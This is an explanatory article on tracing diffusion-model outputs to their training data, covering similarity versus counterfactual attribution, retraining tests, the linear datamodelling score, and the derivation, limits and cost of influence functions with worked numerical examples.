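# Tracing the outputs of diffusion models to their training data with influence functions

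## What does it mean to trace a generated image to its training data?

Training-data attribution scores training examples by how much each contributed to a particular behaviour or output of a model. This is hard for diffusion models, which generate most AI images, video and audio. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, then creates a new sample by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. The finished image contains no record of which training examples shaped it. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, are one way to trace those examples. They estimate how a trained model would change if it had learned without some of its data.

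People want such estimates for practical reasons, such as finding and deleting the training images responsible for an undesirable output. In *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024) point to the lawsuits over copyrighted works in training sets. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) mention dividing royalties from generated music.

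Suppose a diffusion model produces a painting and someone asks which training images it came from. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, examined two such cases, using models from which they could remove everything learned from one artist. The first model had trained on 1,336 artworks. Pixel by pixel, the closest of these to one of its outputs was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. When Dai and Gifford removed Campin's works and generated the image again from the same random noise, they got a significantly different picture. The second model had trained on 50,000 artworks, and the closest match to its output was *View of Castel Gandolfo* by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones. Removing everything by Jones hardly changed the picture.

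Tracing a generated image to its training data can mean finding the training images that look most like it (similarity), or finding those without which the output would have been different (counterfactual influence). The answers can differ, because every output has a closest match in the training set, even if the output would have been the same without that match.

### Resemblance and influence

Similarity attribution ranks training images by how closely they resemble the output. It can compare raw pixels, as it did for the two paintings, or the vectors that a network such as CLIP assigns to images, which are close together when the images have similar content. This takes little compute and doesn't require access to the model that made the image. *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023) describes the approach as scalable and based on the intuition that a training image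 is more likely to have influenced an output that resembles it.

Similarity doesn't depend on the model, which is also its weakness. An output would be just as similar to *View of Castel Gandolfo* if the model had never trained on that painting. *GUDA* (2026), which attributes images to whole groups of training data, makes this objection to CLIP scores, arguing that they measure association rather than the effect of removing the data. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise argues that feature-space similarity often performs poorly because it doesn't account for how the generative model behaves.

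The two answers can pick out different images. A training image that resembles the output may be dispensable because the model can learn the same thing from many others. An image that looks unlike the output as a whole may still have influenced part of it. In *The Journey, Not the Destination*, Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) note that some training images might be responsible for the background of a picture and others for the object in front. The two answers coincide in cases of memorisation, where a model reproduces a training image almost exactly and a few near-identical training images account for the result.

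An earlier paper, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), measured the overlap between the training images that most resemble a generated image and those that most influence it. The experiment used sets of only 384 small images, of handwritten digits or clothing, and retrained a model without each image in turn. For each of 1,024 generated samples, it compared the eight training images nearest in pixels with the eight whose removal changed the output most. The two lists shared at least one image for 283 samples, compared with about 159 expected by chance. Resemblance is therefore weak evidence of influence even with training sets this small, and the two rankings agree less as the sets grow.

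Influence functions are meant to estimate the counterfactual answer. Understanding this estimate requires knowing how a training image affects a diffusion model.

### How a diffusion model learns and draws

The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Training repeats one small exercise a great many times. The program picks a training image $x$, picks a noise level $t$ at random between 1 and $T$ (Ho and colleagues used $T = 1000$), and draws an array $\epsilon$ of Gaussian noise with the same shape as the image. It then mixes the two:

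$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ follows a fixed schedule, falling from almost 1 at the lowest noise level to almost 0 at the highest. At level 500, the mixture is about 0.28 times the image plus 0.96 times the noise, so a person would make out little of the original. A neural network receives the noisy image and the noise level and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared error of that prediction.

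Averaged over noise levels and noise draws, this error is the denoising loss on the image:

$$\ell(\theta, x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\; t\big)\big\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $x$ for the clean image, $t$ for the noise level, $\epsilon$ for the noise added and $\epsilon_\theta(\cdot, t)$ for the network's prediction of that noise. $\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}$ means the average over random choices of $t$ and $\epsilon$, and the double bars with the exponent mean the sum of squared differences over all pixels and colour channels. In practice one estimates the average from a limited number of draws, so the estimated loss has some random error even for a fixed model and image.

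Training as a whole looks for the parameters that minimise the average of this loss over all $N$ training images:

$$\theta^*(D) = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell(\theta, x_n)$$

where $D$ is the training set. Each image enters the model through its own term in this sum and in no other way. To leave an image out is to delete one term.

To draw a new picture, the program starts at level $T$ with an array of pure noise. The network predicts the noise in the array. The program subtracts a small, scaled part of that prediction, adds a little fresh noise, and moves down one level, repeating these steps until it reaches the bottom. Text-to-image systems also give the network the prompt, and many run the whole procedure on a compressed code for the image instead of on its pixels. The process produces the same picture each time if the model, the prompt and every random draw are fixed.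 This repeatability let Dai and Gifford generate "the same" painting without Campin.

The recipe makes it easy to draw a picture and hard to say how probable that picture was. Many different sequences of noisy images could have ended in the same result, and the probability of the result adds up all of them:

$$p_\theta(x_0) = \int p_\theta(x_0, x_1, \ldots, x_T)\; dx_1 \cdots dx_T$$

where $x_0$ is the finished picture and $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ are its noisier predecessors. For a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels and a thousand steps, the integral runs over some three million dimensions. Ho and colleagues avoid it by working from a bound on the log-probability, and they drop the bound's weighting of the noise levels because the pictures come out better without it. What remains is the denoising loss. Exact calculation is possible in some settings, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues explain, but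 it is then difficult to obtain the gradients that influence functions need. This is why attribution work so often uses the denoising loss on an image as a stand-in for the probability of producing it.

### Stating the counterfactual exactly

The query is the generated output that someone wants to trace to its training data. The measurement, written $m$, is a number computed from the model and the query, such as the denoising loss on the query. The researcher wants to predict how $m$ would change if certain examples were removed from the training data.

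A unit is the part of the training data to which an output might be attributed, which could be one image, all images of one person, or all works of one artist. The choice of unit affects the answer. For example, a model may still produce an output if *Man in Prayer* is removed from its training data, but not if all of Campin's works are removed.

A leave-one-out counterfactual removes exactly one unit and keeps everything else. For a unit $z$, the influence is the difference

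$$\mathrm{Inf}(z) = m\big(\theta^*(D)\big) - m\big(\theta^*(D \setminus z)\big)$$

where $D \setminus z$ is the training set without $z$. When the measurement is the denoising loss, a negative value means that the loss on the query rises without $z$, so $z$ was helping the model to produce something like the query. Some papers reverse the sign.

One can also skip the measurement and compare the images directly. Dai and Gifford hold the prompt and sampling noise fixed, regenerate the image without the unit of training data, and record how much it changes. In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Dai explained that if the output stays the same after some data is removed, "then that piece of data didn't affect the output".

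Leave-one-out is a reasonable rule for one unit at a time, but it can miss the influence of duplicates. If the training set contains two near-identical copies of a painting, removing either one changes almost nothing because the other remains, so leave-one-out gives both an influence of about zero. Removing both might change the output a great deal. A score of zero therefore shows only that the output would stay the same without that unit, given all the others, and the model may still have learned from it.

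### Retraining, and why it cannot settle every case

The direct way to find out what a model would have produced without some data is to train it again without that data. This is called counterfactual retraining, and researchers judge the methods in this field against it. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2024) calls retraining from scratch the "gold-standard" check. Retraining is the standard because it requires no theory of how the network learns; a model that never trained on an image has no trace of it, however that image affected the original model's parameters.

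This method requires one training run per unit. Dai and Gifford estimate that a single run takes days to weeks and that there could be from a thousand to a million or more sources. A million one-day runs would occupy one machine for about 2,700 years. They carried out the full exercise on a tiny scale, with sets of 256 and 1,024 handwritten digits, which required training 1,282 models.

Even with unlimited computing, the answer would be uncertain, because training depends on a random seed that sets the initial parameters and the order of the images. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, stress that retraining on the same dataset will generally give a different model. If a researcher removes an image, retrains and sees a change, the cause may be the missing image or the seed. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence scores are also inconsistent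 across seeds.

One remedy is to average over many runs, but a small effect requires a great many. If removing an image shifts the measurement by a tenth of its standard deviation across seeds, it would take about 800 runs with the image and 800 without it for the shift to reach twice its standard error. Another remedy is to fix the randomness. In their 384-image experiment, Dai and Gifford gave every model the same initial parameters and the same order of images, and replaced the removed image with a plain black one. This removes much of the noise, but the result is then about one particular training run.

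Averaging over seeds can also hide an effect. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training example whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made the retrained models' predictions vary widely across seeds. They propose defining influence as a change in the whole distribution of outcomes over seeds, with a change in the mean as a special case.

Georgiev and colleagues observed that two diffusion models trained on the same dataset tend to produce similar images from the same sampling noise. Serrà and colleagues removed a random 40% of the data, retrained from scratch, and still got strikingly similar images. So it makes sense to compare an image with the version a retrained model generates from the same noise, because a large difference between them is unlikely to come from the training seed. But the 40% result also suggests that a single training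 image can be expected to have very little effect.

### The linear datamodelling score

Since nobody can check every leave-one-out prediction, researchers check attribution methods on larger removals. The most common test is the linear datamodelling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced for classifiers and language models and Georgiev and colleagues adapted to diffusion models. For one query it works like this:

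1. Draw a number of random subsets of the training set, typically with half the images in each.
2. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the images in it. The sum is the method's prediction of the measurement for a model that trains on that subset.
3. Train models on each subset with several training seeds, compute the measurement on the query for each model, and average over the seeds.
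4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the predictions and the averages.

A method's LDS is the mean of this correlation over many queries. A score of 1 means the method ranked the retrained models in exactly the right order, 0 means its ranking was no better than chance, and −1 means its ranking was exactly reversed.

For example, if we retrain one model on each of five subsets, we can rank the five models once by their predicted measurements and once by their actual measurements.

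| Retrained model | Predicted rank | Actual rank | Difference $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. With $n = 5$ models, Spearman's formula gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8$$

The method swapped two neighbouring pairs and otherwise got the order right. With only five models, this is weak evidence. Eight of the 120 possible orderings score 0.8 or higher, so a random guess would do as well one time in fifteen. Real evaluations use many more models. Park and colleagues recommend 100 to 500, and Georgiev and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 random halves of each dataset. Retraining this many models is practical because the same models can be reused for every query and every attribution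 method.

The score compares only ranks, so a method can score 1 and still be wrong about the size of every change. The prediction sums the influences of individual images, which assumes that images act independently. The two copies of a painting break this assumption because their leave-one-out influences sum to zero, but training on a subset that lacks both may yield a very different model.

Seed noise also pulls the score towards zero. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, write $\lambda$ for the variance due to the training seed divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. With $R$ seeds per subset, an ordinary (Pearson) correlation shrinks by the factor

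$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

and the rank correlation behaves much the same way. On an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, they estimated $\lambda$ at about 3.4. By this formula a flawless method would score only about 0.48 there with one seed per subset, and 0.77 with five. For two language tasks the ratio was far lower, 0.19 and 0.39, so the figure for a classifier cannot simply be carried over to a diffusion model. Still, a low LDS may be partly the fault of the test, and scores from studies that used different numbers of seeds are not directly comparable.

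### Retraining without the top-ranked images

The other standard test is to delete the training images that a method ranks as most important for a query, retrain the model, and see what has changed. If the ranking is right, this should have a larger effect than deleting the same number of images chosen by another method or at random.

Studies differ in what they measure after deleting training images and retraining the model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues delete 2% or 10% of the data and record how much the denoising loss on the query rises. Georgiev and colleagues delete the top 200, 500 or 1,000 images. In one version, they regenerate the picture from the same sampling noise and measure how much its pixels change. In another, they use the retrained model for only part of the denoising process, generate 5,000 images, and compare them as a group with images from the original model. Neither version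 uses the denoising loss, which is useful because that loss is only a proxy for the picture's probability.

Each query needs its own retrained model, for each method and each number of deletions. Fifty queries with three deletion sizes require 150 training runs per method, so these tests usually cover few queries. They also examine only the top of the ranking, whereas the LDS uses the scores of all the images. Because the deletions are so large, a list of 1,000 images can pass the test even if no single image on it makes any difference. Dai and Gifford object that most attribution methods have been shown to find influential groups of images but have not been tested on a leave-one-out benchmark.

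## How can the effect of removing an image be estimated without retraining?

Retraining shows the effect of one removal at a time, whereas influence functions use a single trained model to estimate the effect of removing any training image. They calculate how fast the trained parameters start to change as the image's weight in the training loss is reduced. The estimate assumes that the parameters keep changing at that rate until the weight reaches zero.

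Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to measure how much an estimate depends on individual observations. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to deep learning in 2017, in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, to find the training examples responsible for a model's prediction on a given test example. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that leaving out one example among millions will barely change a model's overall behaviour, but one can still ask which examples mattered most for one prediction.

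### From a small change in weight to a prediction

Write $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ for the average loss over all $N$ training images, and $\theta^*$ for the parameters that minimise it. Now reduce the weight of one image $z$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$:

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \big[\,\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \varepsilon\,\ell(\theta, z)\,\big]$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$ this is the original model. With $\varepsilon = 1/N$ the subtracted term cancels the image's own term in the average, so the image is gone. (The other terms are still divided by $N$ instead of $N-1$, but multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum.)

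At a minimum, the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}\big(\theta(\varepsilon)\big) - \varepsilon\,\nabla\ell\big(\theta(\varepsilon), z\big) = 0$$

This holds for every small $\varepsilon$, so the derivative of the left side with respect to $\varepsilon$ is also zero. At $\varepsilon = 0$ that gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} - \nabla\ell(\theta^*, z) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\theta^*, z)$$

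where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $\mathcal{L}$ at $\theta^*$. This is the rate at which the optimum moves as the image loses weight. If the rate stayed constant all the way to $\varepsilon = 1/N$, the parameters would move by $1/N$ times this amount. Multiplying by the gradient of the measurement $m$ turns the movement of the parameters into a change in the measurement:

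$$m(\text{without } z) - m(\text{with } z) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\;\nabla m(\theta^*)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\theta^*, z)$$

Adding up the estimates for individual images gives an estimate of the effect of removing them as a group. Mlodozeniec and colleagues apply this form of the formula to diffusion models, with the denoising loss as $\ell$.

Reading the formula from right to left:

- $\nabla\ell(\theta^*, z)$ is the gradient of the loss on the training image. In the trained model the gradients of all the images cancel out. Taking one away leaves an imbalance, which pushes the parameters towards values that fit that image less well.
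- $H^{-1}$, the inverse Hessian, converts this push into a movement. Where the training loss curves steeply, the other images hold the parameters tightly and the push moves them little. Where the loss is nearly flat, the same push moves them a long way.
- $\nabla m(\theta^*)$ is the gradient of the measurement, which shows how sensitive the measurement is to each parameter. An image can move the parameters a great deal and still have no influence on a query, if the query doesn't depend on the parameters that moved.
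- $1/N$ is the weight that the image had in the first place.

The formula gives the change in the loss on the query when the image is removed, so a positive number means that the loss rises. The influence $\mathrm{Inf}(z)$ defined earlier has the opposite sign. So does Koh and Liang's original version, because they calculated the effect of giving an example more weight.

The calculation links a training image to the query only through the model's parameters, without comparing the two pixel by pixel. It requires one gradient for each training image, one for the query, and the inverse Hessian, which can only be approximated for a large network.

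### A worked example

Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, which is its prediction for every data point, and is trained on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 by minimising the average squared error. The mean minimises this error, so $\theta^* = 4$.

To estimate the effect of removing the 10, we start with the gradient of its loss, which is $2(4 - 10) = -12$. The second derivative of every squared error is 2, so the Hessian of the average is also 2. As we reduce the weight on the 10, the optimum initially moves at a rate of $-12/2 = -6$ per unit of weight removed. Removing the 10 entirely takes away a weight of $1/N = 1/4$, so the predicted shift is $-1.5$, from 4 to 2.5. Retraining gives the mean of 1, 2 and 3, which is 2.

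For a query at 5, suppose the measurement is the squared error, $(\theta - 5)^2$. The original model has a loss of 1 on this query, with gradient $2(4-5) = -2$. The predicted change in loss is $(-2)\times(-1.5) = 3$. The retrained model has a loss of $(2-5)^2 = 9$, so the loss actually rises by 8.

This prediction contains two errors. One is in the parameter, which moves by $-2$ instead of $-1.5$. The other is in the measurement, because the formula replaces a curve with a straight line. If the parameter moves by $\Delta$, the loss on the query changes by

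$$2(\theta^* - 5)\,\Delta + \Delta^2$$

and the formula keeps only the first term. Even with the correct shift of $-2$, it would predict a rise of 4 and miss the other 4.

The parameter error arises because the formula uses the Hessian of all four points. Removing a point also removes its share of the curvature, so the parameter moves further than the formula predicts. That share is called the point's leverage, and here it is $1/4$. Dividing the predicted shift by 1 minus the leverage gives $-1.5/(1 - 1/4) = -2$, which is exactly right, but this does not correct the error in the measurement.

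The same calculation for each of the four points gives this table:

| Point removed | Predicted optimum | Retrained optimum | Predicted change in query loss | Actual change in query loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | 5.00 | −1.50 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 4.67 | −1.00 | −0.89 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 4.33 | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 2.00 | +3.00 | +8.00 |

The predicted changes in loss are all the wrong size but in the right order, so a test based on ranks would give this method a perfect score. The example also shows that influence is different from resemblance. The training point closest to the query is 3, but the model fits the query slightly better without it. Only 10, the point furthest from the query, improves the fit, because it pulls the mean upwards.

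The parameter error is larger when we remove a group of examples. If we remove both 3 and 10, the formula adds $+0.25$ and $-1.5$ and predicts an optimum of 2.75, but the true optimum is 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2. In this model, when we remove a fraction $f$ of the data, the predicted shift is always $1-f$ times the true one, so removing half of the data gives a prediction of half the true shift. The LDS can't detect this kind of error, because when the subsets are the same size, all the predicted shifts shrink by the same factor and keep their order.

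### Correcting for leverage

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) generalizes the leverage correction. For each training example, the method replaces the full Hessian with one computed without that example, which statisticians call taking a Newton step. It then adds up these corrected estimates to predict the effect of removing a group. In the example above, it predicts an optimum of 2.33 when 3 and 10 are both removed. That is closer to the true optimum of 1.5 than the uncorrected 2.75, but still wrong, because each correction accounts for the loss of only one point's curvature when two points are removed.

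The correction is cheap for logistic regression, a simple classifier that weighs up a list of features. There the leverage of example $i$ is

$$h_i = \hat{y}_i(1 - \hat{y}_i)\; x_i^{\top} H^{-1} x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the example's list of features, $\hat{y}_i$ is the probability that the model assigns to one of the two classes, and $H$ is the Hessian of the summed loss. One divides the ordinary influence estimate by $1 - h_i$, with no further matrix to invert.

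Rubinstein and Hopkins tested this on five classification tasks, including dogs against fish, spam against ordinary email, and natural against artificial sounds. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, refitted the model, and compared the estimated changes in predictions and losses with the actual ones. The rescaled estimates were more accurate on every dataset, while the ordinary ones were typically too small. In another test, they added a wrongly labelled picture of a car to the training set and estimated the effect of removing it. The ordinary estimates again tended to be too small.

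The size of the correction depends on the number of model parameters per training example. On a set of film reviews, each described by 512 features, the two methods agreed when there were far more reviews than features, and the ordinary method got worse as the number of reviews fell. This matters for neural networks, which often have more parameters than training examples.

The results also help explain why influence functions can rank examples well while getting the sizes of their effects wrong. If every example has roughly the same leverage, as in the table above, the ordinary estimates are all too small by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. But in the task of telling cats from dogs, the groups that Rubinstein and Hopkins removed had different leverages, and ordinary influence functions ranked them in the wrong order.

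All of these tests used logistic regression, so they don't show how much the correction would improve attribution for diffusion models. The correction would also be harder to compute for diffusion models. The shortcut works in logistic regression because each example contributes to the Hessian in a single direction. A diffusion model predicts 3,072 numbers for a 32-by-32-pixel colour image at each of many noise levels, so one image can contribute in many directions.

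### Which assumptions fail for neural networks?

The derivation relies on the one-parameter model having a single optimum and on our having found it exactly. It also treats removal as a small change and the effects of different examples as additive. Neural networks violate all four assumptions to some degree.

The first assumption is that there is a unique optimum. This fails if we replace $\theta$ in the example with the sum of two parameters, $\theta_1 + \theta_2$, because every pair that adds up to 4 is then optimal. The Hessian has no inverse, because raising one parameter and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the loss. Gradient descent stops at whichever optimal pair is closest to where it started. If the original parameters are 3 and 1 and we continue training without the 10, we arrive at 2 and 0. If we instead retrain without it from 0 and 0, we arrive at 1 and 1.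 In this toy model both pairs make the same prediction, but two optima of a neural network can produce different outputs.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that the Hessian of a neural network often has directions in which the loss is flat or curves downwards. Koh and Liang used damping, which adds a small positive constant to the diagonal of the Hessian so that it has an inverse. Damping also changes the answer. In the one-parameter example, adding 2 to the Hessian would halve the predicted shift from $-1.5$ to $-0.75$. Kreer, Wu and colleagues, in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse by replacing the calculation at a single setting of the parameters with averages over a distribution of settings.

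The second assumption is that training has converged. People usually stop earlier, to save computation or prevent overfitting. The gradients of the training images then don't cancel out, so further training would change the parameters even if no image were removed.

The assumption that the change is small is more reasonable when one removes a single image from a large training set, because that image's weight was only $1/N$. But noise from the training seed makes the true effect of such a removal hardest to measure. A straight-line approximation is much less justified for the large removals that researchers can check, such as half of the dataset.

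Adding up the estimates for individual images fails when the images can substitute for each other, as duplicates can. Two identical copies of a painting have identical gradients, so the estimated effect of removing both is exactly twice that of removing one, even if the true effect of removing both is much larger.

### What the formula computes in practice

By 2020 there was evidence that these failures mattered. Samyadeep Basu and colleagues compared influence estimates for neural networks with leave-one-out retraining, found that they often disagreed, and concluded that the estimates were fragile. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, tried to find out where the disagreement comes from. They split it into five parts:

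1. Leave-one-out retraining starts from random parameters, while the formula follows the existing optimum as it moves (the warm-start gap).
2. Damping keeps the estimate close to the original parameters (the proximity gap).
3. The original model hadn't finished training, so some of the difference after retraining comes from additional training and not from the missing example (the non-convergence gap).
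4. The formula replaces a curve with a straight line (the linearisation error).
5. The computer only approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient (the solver error).

They measured each part of the disagreement on classification, regression, image reconstruction and language modelling tasks. The three gaps accounted for most of it. For most of the networks, the linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller.

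Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are a good estimate of something other than leave-one-out retraining, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. For squared error it is the solution of

$$\arg\min_\theta\;\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\lVert f(\theta, x_n) - f(\theta^s, x_n)\big\rVert^2 \;-\; \varepsilon\,\ell(\theta, z) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta^s\rVert^2$$

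Here $\theta^s$ is the parameters at the point where training stopped, $f(\theta, x_n)$ is the model's output on example $x_n$, and $\lambda$ is the damping strength. The first term keeps the outputs on the training data close to what they were. The second makes the model fit the removed example less well, and the third keeps the parameters from moving far. The original model is the exact solution when $\varepsilon = 0$, even if training never converged. In the one-parameter example, with no damping and $\varepsilon = 1/4$, the solution is 2, which retraining also gives, but for a neural network the solution can be far from the result of retraining.

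So the formula estimates how a finished model would change if someone made it worse at one example while changing everything else as little as possible. Bae and colleagues argue that people often need this estimate, for example to find mislabelled data. They add that leave-one-out retraining is a poor guide when the model hasn't converged, because it mixes the effect of the missing example with the effect of longer training.

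Their defence is less helpful for someone who wants to know whether a model would have produced a certain picture if it had never trained on an artist's work. That question is about a model trained from scratch without the work, so an accurate estimate of a small adjustment to the existing model doesn't answer it.

Sindlinger and colleagues used a different method to test whether influence functions find the data that a behaviour came from. They worked with language models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on data that included sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact, and another on the same data with all those sentences removed. They kept the test questions that only the first model got right, so they knew which sentences had made the difference. On average, the sentences that influence functions ranked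 highest were relevant to the question, but they didn't always contain the construction or fact.

### Influence over many training runs

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* defends influence functions in a way that keeps their link with retraining. The derivation works at any local minimum where the Hessian has an inverse. If there are several such minima, the formula predicts how the one that training reached will move. Mlodozeniec and colleagues begin with this point to correct what they see as a common misconception, that influence functions apply only to convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and can't have separate valleys.

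That leaves minima with flat directions, which are typical of large networks. Here the paper uses unrolled differentiation, a method that tracks the effect of an example through every step of training. Let $r_t$ be the rate at which the parameters at step $t$ change as example $z$ loses weight. If each step uses the whole training set, then

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\, r_t + \eta_t\,\nabla\ell(\theta_t, z)$$

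where $\eta_t$ is the size of the step, $H_t$ is the Hessian at that point and $I$ is the identity matrix. Each step passes on part of the earlier effect and adds a new contribution from the example. In the one-parameter model, with $\theta$ already at 4, a step size of 0.25 and the number 10 losing weight, $r_t$ goes from 0 to $-3$, $-4.5$, $-5.25$ and so on towards $-6$. This is the value of $H^{-1}\nabla\ell$ that we calculated before.

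Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that the same holds much more generally, including when each step uses a random batch of data. If training runs for long enough and settles at a local minimum, $r_t$ converges to the influence function plus a component along the flat directions of the loss. The proof requires that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, that training approaches the minimum fast enough, and that the example's gradient has no component along the flat directions. It doesn't require convexity or a unique optimum. If training settles at a saddle point instead, where the loss curves down in some direction, they expect $r_t$ to grow without limit.

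The theorem was checked on a small network trained to predict the strength of concrete. Late in training, the changes predicted by influence functions and by unrolled differentiation had a correlation of about 90%. The flat directions, which influence functions miss, made almost no difference to the predictions.

The result suggests using influence functions to estimate the range of models that retraining could produce, rather than to predict what one retrained model would do. One can train several models on the full dataset with different seeds, shift each by its own influence estimate, and treat the shifted models as a sample of what retraining without the example would produce. One can then compare the original and shifted models by their average measurement, by how much the measurement varies, or by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the values of one distribution must move to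 turn it into the other.

On this view, poor results in leave-one-out tests may come from noise. In another experiment with the concrete data, the team removed each of four training examples in turn and retrained with 500 seeds each time. The correlation between predicted and actual measurements was close to zero for individual models but approached 90% when the team averaged over hundreds of seeds. This is encouraging, but it covers only four examples and one query, and the predictions came from exact unrolled differentiation rather than influence functions, which require less computation.

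A larger experiment did use influence functions. The team trained an image classifier on the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10 with ten seeds, then removed the 5,000 images whose removal was estimated to improve it most. They chose these images either separately for each seed or from the average estimates over all ten. The shared list improved average accuracy more than the separate lists did. The separate lists should have worked at least as well if influence functions could predict individual training runs, so the result supports the idea that the estimates describe training runs in general better than any particular run.

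Whether influence functions can predict the whole distribution is less clear. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested this with small networks trained on the concrete data and on handwritten digits. They made 20 versions of each dataset, each missing a random 10% of the examples, and trained 50 models on every version. Only unrolled differentiation, not influence functions, could predict how much the removal would change the variance of the measurement.

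The choice of distribution feature also matters. When the team ranked the 20 removals by their actual effects, the top tenth by change in average and the top tenth by Wasserstein distance overlapped by 47% for concrete and 54% for digits. For change in average and change in variance, the overlap was only 8% and 11%, about what chance would produce.

The paper's one experiment with a diffusion model shows a similar disagreement between rankings. The team trained five latent diffusion models, which work on compressed codes for images, on the ArtBench-10 collection of artworks, changing only the training seed. For each of several generated images, they estimated how much removing each training image would change the denoising loss on that image. They ranked the training images by the average change over the five models, by the Wasserstein distance between the five original and five predicted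 values, and by the change in a single model.

The top artworks differed across the three rankings. The list of most influential paintings can therefore depend on whether the estimate comes from one model or five, and on how the five are combined. The experiment doesn't show which list is best, because the team didn't retrain any of the diffusion models without the top-ranked images. Five seeds are also very few for comparing distributions, and the concrete experiment needed hundreds to detect the effect of one example, so some of the disagreement between the lists may be noise.

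### Differentiating the ideal model instead

There is also a way to derive influence for diffusion models that doesn't involve the parameters. Scarvelis and Solomon (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models*, start from the score function, which gives the direction in which a noisy image would become more probable fastest. Predicting the noise in an image amounts to estimating this direction. For any set of training images, the best possible score function has an exact formula, so one can calculate how it changes when some images gain weight:

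$$g_t(x_t) = \frac{\nu_t(x_t)}{\rho_t(x_t)}\,\big(s_t^{\nu}(x_t) - s_t^{\rho}(x_t)\big)$$

In this formula, $x_t$ is a noisy image at noise level $t$, $\rho$ is the distribution of the whole training set, and $\nu$ is the distribution of the chosen images alone. The probability densities of $x_t$ under these distributions are $\rho_t(x_t)$ and $\nu_t(x_t)$, and the corresponding score functions are $s_t^{\rho}$ and $s_t^{\nu}$. Reversing the sign gives the effect of removing the images instead of adding weight to them.

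The fraction is large only where the noisy image could plausibly have come from the chosen images. An artwork therefore affects the generation of a picture mainly at the steps where the half-finished picture could pass for a noisy version of that artwork. Scarvelis and Solomon add up these effects along the path from noise to finished image to predict how the picture itself would change, not only a number such as its denoising loss. They need the images whose effect they want to estimate and the derivatives of the model's output with respect to its input, but they don't need a Hessian or access to the parameters or the training procedure.

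The predictions correlated with the actual changes in generated images after retraining and after fine-tuning. The approach's weakness is that it differentiates the ideal score function, which a real network only approximates. When a network learns something general from an artwork and uses it in pictures that look nothing like that artwork, the fraction in the formula will be close to zero, so the estimate will miss the influence.

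## What makes the calculation expensive, and how is it made affordable?

Influence functions replace thousands of training runs with one calculation, but it is a large calculation. Mlodozeniec and colleagues carried it out for a diffusion model with 38.3 million parameters that had trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. Even for a model this small, three things are expensive:

- The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. Here that means about $1.5 \times 10^{15}$ entries, or almost 6 petabytes at 32 bits each, before anyone tries to invert it.
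- The formula needs the gradient of the loss on every training image. Each gradient has 38.3 million entries, so the gradients of all 50,000 images come to 7.7 terabytes.
- Each gradient is an average over noise levels and noise draws. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used 250 draws per image. That makes 12.5 million passes through the network, as many as in 250 rounds through the training set. Training the model took 410 rounds.

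The need for so many noise draws is specific to diffusion models. For a classifier, a single pass through the network gives the exact loss on an example.

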